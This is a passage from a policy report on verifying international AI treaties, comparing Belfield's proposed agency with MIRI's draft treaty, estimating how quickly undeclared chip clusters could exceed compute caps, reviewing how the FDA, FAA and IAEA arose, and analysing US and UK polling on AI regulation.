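| Seals and cameras | Tamper-proof cameras and limits on the connections between chips | Owners need to keep using the chips |
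| Laboratory samples | Inspectors rerun some of the declared work to see whether it matches | This may expose trade secrets |
| Board reports a breach to the Security Council | A new council decides what to do | The United States and China would have to act against themselves |

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because an inspector can count them exactly, so a missing chip is never a measurement error. But nobody knows how many missing chips would matter. The number needed for a dangerous model falls whenever algorithms improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little.

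### Two designs

Belfield would build up to inspections gradually. Countries would first adopt domestic rules for training runs above 10^26 FLOP. An International AI Agency would then align these rules and monitor whether countries enforced them. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with joint evaluations of models and later trying out data centre inspections. Like the IAEA, it would also help members benefit from the technology it oversees.

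To give countries a reason to join, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, most countries give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Under the chip agreement, a country couldn't import advanced chips unless the agency had certified its domestic rules. The agreement would begin with a registry and a unique identifier for each chip, then add random audits and eventually hardware features.

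A country that can't make advanced chips would have a strong reason to join. China, whose participation matters most, would have much less reason, because Huawei already makes enough chips for a frontier training run, at least in theory.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty that would start with the United States and China. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, so its limits are far stricter than those in the US bills.

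| Training compute | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report the code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, to train an existing model further | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

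The main cap is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded it. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

Each country would have 120 days to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. It would have to update its register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. The treaty would also restrict research into better chips and into cheaper or more powerful ways to train general-purpose models. To enforce these research restrictions, inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

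The research limits are the most intrusive part of the treaty, but without them the compute cap would soon lose its effect. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for the same performance roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a developer four years from now could do with 10^24 FLOP what takes about 8 × 10^25 today.

Inspectors would have a very different job under each design. Belfield's agency would have to judge whether each country's safety rules were adequate and whether developers followed them, even though nobody has good tests for the worst risks. Inspectors under the MIRI treaty would mainly check whether anyone had trained a model with more compute than a fixed limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts compute limits for this reason. International approval of each developer's safety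 case might be better in principle, but AI safety research isn't advanced enough to support it. A halt is therefore easier to verify than safe development, but persuading governments to accept one is much harder.

### How long would cheating take?

A cluster of 16 H100s is the largest that could stay undeclared under the MIRI treaty. Scher and colleagues assume that it uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' top speed, and achieves half of that speed. Each chip then performs about 10^15 operations per second, and reaching the main cap takes:

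10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

At the slower chip speed used in the previous section, it would take about five years. The limit on further training is easier to break, because at the faster speed the same 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, and anyone can download a strong open-weight model to start from.

Larger secret clusters would be faster. The table uses the same assumptions and adds how hard the drafters think each size of cluster would be to find.

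| Undeclared H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Could authorities find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |

A cluster of 1,000 chips is the most worrying case. It could exceed the main cap in under two weeks, and the drafters aren't sure anyone would find it. They give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, so 1,000 would cost around $31 million, which is very little for a government.

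But a model trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP would be weaker than many that already exist. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the same 1,000 chips would have to run for more than three years, which would give inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers much longer to notice. This delay is the best argument for such a low cap, but it would shrink if research continued. After two more years of threefold annual improvement, those chips could produce an equally capable model in about four months.

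### Who would do the inspecting?

Past treaties offer some guidance. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an international institution 5% of the time. Treaties with more members used international inspectors 47% of the time.

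Mutual inspection can be very thorough. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But mutual inspection would be much harder to organise among a hundred countries, and its findings are easier to dismiss as political than those of a neutral institution.

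Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new AI organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Governments are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally, so unusual compute use could trigger a challenge inspection automatically.

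Their analysis came from a two-day research event, and it shows what negotiators wrote into treaties, which is weaker evidence of what worked. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives a clearer example of what happens without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

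The MIRI treaty combines the two models. A technical body would coordinate the work, but the United States and China would also check each other directly. Because the treaty's two-member council would act only by consensus, either country could block an inspection of its data centres. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoided this problem. It provides for a 15-member council, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, that could approve an inspection by majority vote. The country to be inspected would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. This is a better way to catch cheating, but the United States and China would probably be less willing to join a system in which other countries could outvote them.

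### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Unlike plutonium, a model is easy to copy. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up about a terabyte, so a thief could carry it on a portable drive, and no inspector could count the copies. It would also fit in the combined memory of 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), so a cluster small enough to stay undeclared could run it. The treaty could stop someone from training such a model but would do little to control one that already exists.

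Scher and colleagues accept this and argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Otherwise, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing models, which is more invasive and may not be possible. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously help enough with AI research to require such monitoring. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before makes that judgement look out of date.

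Chips also have ordinary uses. Nuclear material does too, but an inspector can learn a lot from its enrichment, because most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3–5% and weapons typically need about 90%. The same AI chips can run a medical model and, hours later, train a cyberweapon. One partial solution is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training currently needs much faster links than running a finished model. Better methods of training across distant machines would make this less effective, which is partly why the treaty restricts research into such methods.

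Commercial secrets are a harder problem. Under the MIRI treaty, the technical body's staff could examine all the code and data for a monitored training run, and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs at American companies. Inspectors couldn't remove data or storage devices, but they could remember useful ideas. Neither government trusts the other with such information. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models' outputs, an accusation China called "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

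Chips that report on their own use could reduce the need for inspectors inside data centres. But Scher and colleagues cite estimates that chips able to resist secret cheating by a government would take two to five years to develop, plus more time to install. Inspections would be hard to staff in the meantime. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an arms inspector's salary at $80,000 to $130,000, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for a senior frontier AI engineer.

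Even a successful inspection may not stop a violation. Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. A four-year delay would matter more in AI because algorithms improve quickly. Iran later accepted strict limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief, but the United States withdrew from that deal in 2018, as Wasil recounts. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

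Syria's case shows how a powerful ally can protect a violator. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor, and the Council took no action. Wasil describes how the separate body that polices chemical weapons suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but the Security Council, where Syria's ally Russia has a veto, blocked stronger measures.

The United States and China both have that veto, so the Council could not punish either of them for breaking an AI treaty. MIRI's draft therefore includes "protective actions", as its earlier version calls them. If sanctions and other pressure failed, a country could sabotage or seize another's AI chips, or destroy them in a military attack, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. This is a much greater commitment than anything in the NPT, and it could start a war if the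 intelligence was wrong.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have not agreed to any inspections. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

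Presidents Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. They agreed to create a communication channel for incidents and hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House also said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government's statement still used "AI" throughout the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

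In November, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing advice about tests is much less demanding than letting the other country watch them.

The channel is still closer to a demand than a detailed plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree which incidents to pass on. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, although the FRONTIER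 Act would create one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement included this. That week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

China sounds more open to cooperation. Xi said in September that AI must always stay "under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In 2025, China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. But The Straits Times reports that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. The MIRI treaty might well do that, because American companies could keep using their existing models while nobody trained larger ones. American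 negotiators would object to losing their country's lead, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge the United States would give up.

The United Nations has made more progress on advice than on enforcement. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither has the power to inspect a data centre.

### Does a treaty text help before governments want one?

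The MIRI drafters write that the political will for a treaty doesn't yet exist, and Scher and colleagues repeated this when they published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026. The drafters don't claim that their text will create political will, but they think that leaders who understood the danger would want a treaty, and that a prepared text would then save time. Until then, they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter rules as support grows.

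The numbers are also provisional: the earlier version describes them as best guesses, kept in the text "to help it feel more concrete". A real treaty might well leave them out. The NPT doesn't specify how inspections work, and each country settled those details separately with the IAEA. So governments can sign a treaty before its working rules are finished, provided they trust the process for writing them.

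A detailed draft also reveals problems that are hard to see in a general call for an "IAEA for AI." Readers need a specific chip limit and voting rule to see that a 1,000-chip cluster might escape detection or that either great power could veto an inspection of itself. Researchers can then work on these problems while governments are still unwilling to negotiate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that such work can also make agreements more likely by reducing the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises.

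The incident channel needs detail sooner than the treaty does, because both governments have already agreed to set it up. They could begin with the incidents that the FRONTIER Act would make companies report, such as the theft of a model's weights, and add a deadline for telling the other side.

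## Did earlier regulators begin as detailed proposals?

This year's chip bills could move within days of a scandal because Congress already had their text. According to a popular account of regulation, this is how laws generally pass: a disaster happens when a proposal is already written. If that is right, people who want an AI regulator should write the bill now, even if nobody will vote for it yet. The FDA, the FAA and the IAEA are good test cases because AI proposals cite them so often.

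The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known version of this account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent "streams". People come to see something as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists work out solutions, sometimes years before anyone asks for them. Politics also changes, for example after an election. Major reform becomes possible when someone brings all three together during a "policy window".

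Kingdon's account predicts that the winning proposal will usually exist before the disaster, because policy windows close quickly. It also predicts that even a detailed proposal will fail if the politics are wrong. But it doesn't specify how detailed the proposal must be, and it is hard to disprove, because someone can always explain a failure by saying the politics weren't ready. The dates of documents are a better check, because they show what had been written before each disaster and what was written only afterwards.

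### The food and drug bill, 1933–1938

In 1933, the main US drug law dated from 1906 and let companies sell new medicines without testing them. Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, assembled a group of officials and lawyers to replace it. Cavers, one of the drafters, describes their work in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The group started in late March and had a complete bill by 12 June. Senator Royal Copeland, who later admitted that he hadn't read all of it, introduced the bill that day.

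The bill was very detailed, and some of that detail hurt it. One clause listed 36 diseases and made it false advertising to promote a drug for any of them to the public. Opponents constantly cited this clause as proof that Tugwell wanted to stop people from treating themselves. Cavers thought a list of about ten diseases would have worked almost as well.

The drafters also handled the industry badly. They met drug and food companies in April but had no text to show them, which disappointed the companies and made them suspicious. Cavers later thought the group should have circulated a finished draft before introducing the bill.

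Although the bill was detailed, it did not require companies to get approval before selling a new drug, which is the power people now associate with the FDA. It would have improved the agency's ability to police products already on sale. Cavers thought a licensing system was politically impossible and doubted that the science was ready for one.

The bill then spent five years in Congress. It went through five main versions, and committees printed as many as ten drafts of a single one. The Senate passed it in 1935 and again in 1937. The House passed its own version in 1936, but the chambers could not agree on whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising. Few members of the public knew about it. According to Cavers, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

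In September 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal, and the FDA could seize the remaining stock only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol.

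Cavers concedes that the deaths might have happened even if Congress had passed the 1933 bill. That bill would have let officials seize a dangerous drug only after somebody discovered the danger. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman therefore each introduced a new bill, and Chapman's became part of the main one. A company would have to send safety tests for a new drug to the government, and could sell the drug after 60 days unless officials objected or asked for more time. President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known.

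The FDA's most famous power was not in the prepared text. Its sponsors wrote it in a few months after the disaster and added it to a bill that was already well advanced.

It is less clear that the disaster got the rest of the bill passed. The FDA's history says the public outcry "propelled" it through Congress. Cavers attributes only the new-drug clause directly to the deaths, and says there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. The bill could still have failed in spring 1938. Apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residues, persuaded a House committee to add a provision that would have let a single district court block a regulation nationwide. Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace said keeping the old law would be better than passing the bill with that provision. House and Senate negotiators softened the provision in the final two weeks.

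Earlier drug injuries had not produced a law, even with the bill already written. Ballentine quotes the head of the FDA in 1937 on dinitrophenol, a drug that had been killing and blinding people for several years. The bill was before Congress for much of that time.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The next major drug law began as an attempt to lower prices. Senator Estes Kefauver started hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and in 1961 introduced a bill that would have changed patent rules and given the FDA more control over drug trials. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, according to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian John Swann. In June 1962, administration and industry officials produced a rival version without the patent provisions, and Kefauver's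 bill seemed to have no chance of passing.

By then, the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad. It was not on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had used the 1938 law to keep sending the application back for more evidence. But Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the manufacturer had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors for supposed trials, and that about 20,000 patients took them. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links 17 US births to the drug.

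It took publicity as well as facts to create a policy window. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had seen the birth defects in Europe, told Congress about them in spring 1962. A few news reports followed, with little effect. In July, Kefauver and his staff gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page. The FDA then drafted new provisions for the bill, both chambers passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the *Post* story.

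Kingdon's account fits this case well, including his point that people often have a solution ready before they find the problem it will solve. The law's main new requirement was for companies to prove that a drug works, which would not have stopped thalidomide because it was an effective sedative. The rules on trials responded much more directly to what had happened. *Orphans in the Market* explains that before Congress passed the law, it removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, which had been Kefauver's starting point.

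The law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but officials worked out what that meant afterwards, and the FDA did not set out detailed criteria in a regulation until 1970. Scientists outside the agency supplied many of the ideas. Carpenter and Ezell say that cancer research, especially at the National Cancer Institute, was critical in shaping the FDA's view of testing in phases.

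Congress also ended the 60-day rule, which had let a company proceed if the FDA missed its deadline. Companies now needed the agency's actual approval. The old rule had lasted 24 years, and it closely resembles the default in OpenAI's blueprint.

### The 1958 Federal Aviation Act

Federal approval of aircraft began not after a single famous disaster but after industry leaders lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, because they thought aviation could not grow without federal safety standards. The Commerce Department issued the first type certificate in 1927. Congress created the FAA three decades later, mainly to put civil and military air traffic under one system of control.

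TIME cites a count of 127 aircraft collisions in the United States between 1948 and 1955, with 226 deaths. These collisions did not lead to a new agency. In February 1956, President Eisenhower appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to study the country's aviation facilities. On 30 June that year, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the accident a major factor in the agency's creation.

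But Congress did not create the agency for another two years. Curtis proposed an independent agency in May 1957, and Congress set up a temporary board that August to modernise air traffic control. Two more collisions, each between a military aircraft and an airliner, killed 61 people in April and May 1958. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the second. The FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* describes Eisenhower's message of 13 June asking Congress to act quickly. He signed the Act on 23 August.

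The 1956 collision killed twice as many people as the two in 1958 combined, yet Congress acted much faster in 1958. One explanation is that Congress had Curtis's design by then. *Air Law*, a *Michigan Law Review* article on the Act, puts more weight on the later crashes, which showed the need for unified control of military and civilian flights. Those crashes probably made it harder for the armed forces to defend a separate system. Both explanations are plausible, and the timing doesn't show which is right.

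Even in 1958, Congress did not write the air traffic rules. It gave the new agency the power to write them.

### The Baruch Plan and the IAEA

The atomic bombings of August 1945 were a far greater shock than any of these, and by March 1946 a US government committee led by Dean Acheson, with technical advisers under David Lilienthal, had published a detailed plan. The advisers argued that inspections alone would fail because countries could turn their own nuclear plants to weapons work whenever they chose. They proposed that an international authority control uranium supplies and run every plant capable of producing bomb material. Countries would keep only the safer activities, under licence.

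Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and controls later. In December, 10 of the 12 members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks were deadlocked by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

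Better drafting would not have resolved this disagreement, because under the plan the Soviet Union would have opened its industry to outsiders while the United States was still the only country with the bomb.

Eisenhower's proposal was much more general. In a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, he suggested that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. He left the size of the contributions and the procedures to later talks. Negotiations took almost three years, and a conference of 81 countries approved the Statute of the new agency, the IAEA, in October 1956.

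Baruch's and Eisenhower's proposals differed in much more than detail, so their outcomes don't show that vague proposals do better than detailed ones. Baruch asked countries to hand over control of a strategic industry, while Eisenhower asked for a modest contribution and offered access to nuclear technology. The politics had also changed by the time of Eisenhower's proposal, since Stalin was dead and the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly. A general proposal probably made it easier for the Soviet Union to join the talks without accepting inspections in advance. But the legal text that governments eventually signed was detailed and included a long article on safeguards.

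That article gave inspectors broad rights, but mainly over projects that the IAEA assisted or that countries chose to submit. The agency's first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors, and it added larger reactors and other plants during the 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which extended inspections to all the nuclear material in most countries, took effect more than a decade after the agency opened, as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out. Inspectors gained wider access in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Eisenhower's speech centred on the supply of nuclear material, but this never became a large part of the IAEA's work.

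### A small and biased sample

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars now routinely say that new regulatory laws follow crises. These cases are a weak test of that claim because they are few, and people remember them for a famous disaster, a famous agency or both. They also have no control group, since we cannot observe how 1937 would have gone without the food and drug bill. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, adds that focusing on one notorious drug can hide what was happening inside the regulator before and after.

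A shock does not always lead to a law, even when legislators have a specific proposal and the public supports the idea. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin and Pat Toomey wrote a bipartisan amendment to extend background checks to more gun sales, an idea that about nine in ten Americans supported in polls. In April 2013, the amendment won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Congress passed a narrower gun law in 2022, after another school shooting.

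| Shock | On paper when it happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombings, 1945 | No public plan; a detailed design within eight months | No agreement |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Bill text, without approval of new drugs | Law in about eight months, with approval added |
| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | A study that had just begun | Temporary board after 13 months |
| Two air collisions, 1958 | Design for an independent agency | Law in three months |
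| Thalidomide story, 1962 | Bill text, without the patent provisions | Law in three months |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Earlier bills; a new compromise within four months | Failed in the Senate |

Congress had at least a design before each of the shocks that quickly produced a law. This fits Kingdon's account, but the failures in 1946 and 2013 show that a detailed text isn't enough when determined opponents have the power to block it. The successful laws all passed before their working rules were finished. The criteria for drug trials came eight years after the 1962 law that required the trials, and the IAEA was still extending its inspections four decades after its Statute.

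The 1938 Act also shows why no draft should be treated as final. After five years of work, the bill still lacked the clause that the disaster made necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion of unreleased models suggests that today's AI bills could have similar gaps.

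## Does the public respond to detail?

Polls on AI measure three different things: whether people worry about AI, whether they share a goal such as keeping it under human control, and whether they would accept a particular law and its drawbacks. Campaigners cite the large majorities in these polls as evidence that voters want their proposals, though slightly larger majorities supported the 2013 amendment on background checks for gun buyers, which failed in the Senate. There is plenty of evidence on worry and goals, but much less on particular laws, where detail would matter most.

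### Worry about AI

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was moving too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

How worried the public seems depends on the question. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Both results can be true because someone can think extinction is unlikely and still be concerned about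 it. The ABC poll also found that 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, which a law on catastrophic risk would do little to prevent.

### Goals and their price

Agreement on goals is even broader. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These answers don't reveal much, because neither question included a tradeoff, and even someone lobbying against the FRONTIER Act could agree with both goals.

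Some pollsters do mention a drawback. Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted a faster one, according to elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. More than three-quarters of respondents therefore already wanted companies to slow down or stop, so they probably didn't see slower development as a drawback.

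Losing ground to China is a more convincing drawback, because 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to keep competing with China on AI. But most people still put safety first when pollsters make them choose. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In December 2025, Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Fox News poll came before the hacking incidents of 2026, so those incidents can't have created the preference for safety.

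Neither question specified how much of its lead the United States would lose. Someone who chose safety in these polls might still oppose a licence that could delay an American model for nine months, as the reviews and appeals in S.5616 could.

### The same aim in different words

Three polls in September 2026 asked about stopping AI development and got very different answers. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September and found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted to stop development until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans.

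The answer options probably explain much of the gap. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow development down, and nearly half did. Data for Progress asked only whether people supported or opposed one bill, so those who wanted a milder slowdown had no way to say so. The bill also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and we can't tell which part people liked. The 68% is evidence that the bill sounds attractive in summary, but not that two-thirds of voters would still support it after hearing the case against it.

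Questions about who should regulate AI are just as sensitive to wording. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI, 14% did not, and the other 30% had no clear view. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked that spring about an agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs, about 70% were in favour.

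Voters in the Fox News poll had to pick one overseer, and 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The reported answers don't include a federal agency, so these results don't contradict the earlier polls. But they do show that voters who favor caution disagree about who should enforce it.

Britain offers a cleaner comparison because YouGov asked the same people there about two laws. It polled 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. TIME reported that 87% supported making developers prove their systems were safe before release, while 60% supported banning the development of AI smarter than humans.

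| What the question proposed | In favour | Against | Pollster and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI | 91% (important) | 7% (not important) | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Proof of safety before release (UK) | 87% | Not reported | YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 |
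| A federal agency to regulate AI | 56% | 14% | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 |
| A federal agency like the FDA | About 70% | Not reported | Rethink Priorities, 2023 |
| A ban on smarter-than-human AI (UK) | 60% | Not reported | YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 |
| A pause until a regulator exists, plus a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | Data for Progress, September 2026 |

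Broad aims get more support than named institutions or bans, but support doesn't fall steadily as the proposals become more specific. The agency compared to the FDA got more support than the one described only as federal, perhaps because people know roughly what the FDA does. The difference could also come from the pollsters' methods, and the table as a whole combines polls from two countries, taken over more than three years.

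Even the most specific of these questions describes only a design, with no coverage threshold, test or penalty. None of them is about a treaty with inspections.

### Experiments that vary the design

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of one feature of a proposal because researchers randomly assign who sees which version. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in purpose (safety or innovation), author (government or technology firms) and level (national or international).

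Purpose mattered most. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. That understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. If *s* is the share choosing safety when the purposes differed:

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *s* = 0.56, so *s* ≈ 0.6

The safety proposal therefore won about 60% of the direct contests. The gaps for author and level were only about 3 points each, and by the same calculation, government proposals won about 53% of contests against those from technology firms. Experts designing AI regulators disagree strongly about who should write the rules, but authorship hardly affected the public's choices in this experiment.

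In the experiment, Americans preferred government to companies but had no clear preference between national and international rules. British respondents preferred international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" therefore can't assume that Americans will like a proposal better because it is international. However, the experiment did not mention inspections or which countries would take part.

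Even the less popular options got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that support for regulation doesn't depend on a specific design. This may be partly because the proposals were simple, with no price, penalty or date. Every proposal also specified the same three features, so the experiment tested which design people liked, not how much detail they wanted.

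Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, tested the missing features in a similar experiment on climate agreements in France, Germany, the UK and the US. They varied an agreement's cost, how countries would share that cost, how many would take part and any sanction for missing targets. People preferred agreements that cost less, shared costs according to familiar principles of fairness, included more countries and imposed a small sanction on those that missed their targets. The effects were similar in all four countries.

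This suggests that detail could help an AI treaty as well as hurt it. A voter who dislikes the United States restraining itself might accept a treaty that also bound China and punished cheating. Stating the cost would probably reduce support, but the cost of an AI treaty is much harder to express per household.

Some experimental evidence also favours vagueness. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), Tomz and Van Houweling compared candidates who took a precise position with candidates whose position could lie anywhere within a range. On average, vagueness didn't put voters off, and it sometimes attracted them. When the candidates had party labels, voters tended to assume that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them, but did not assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party.

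"AI safety rules" could work the same way, because someone who wants a complete ban and someone who wants warning labels on chatbots can both support them. The comparison is limited because people vote for candidates for many reasons and a bill must eventually contain specific rules. But it is a good reason not to assume that more detail will make a proposal more popular.

### The missing experiment

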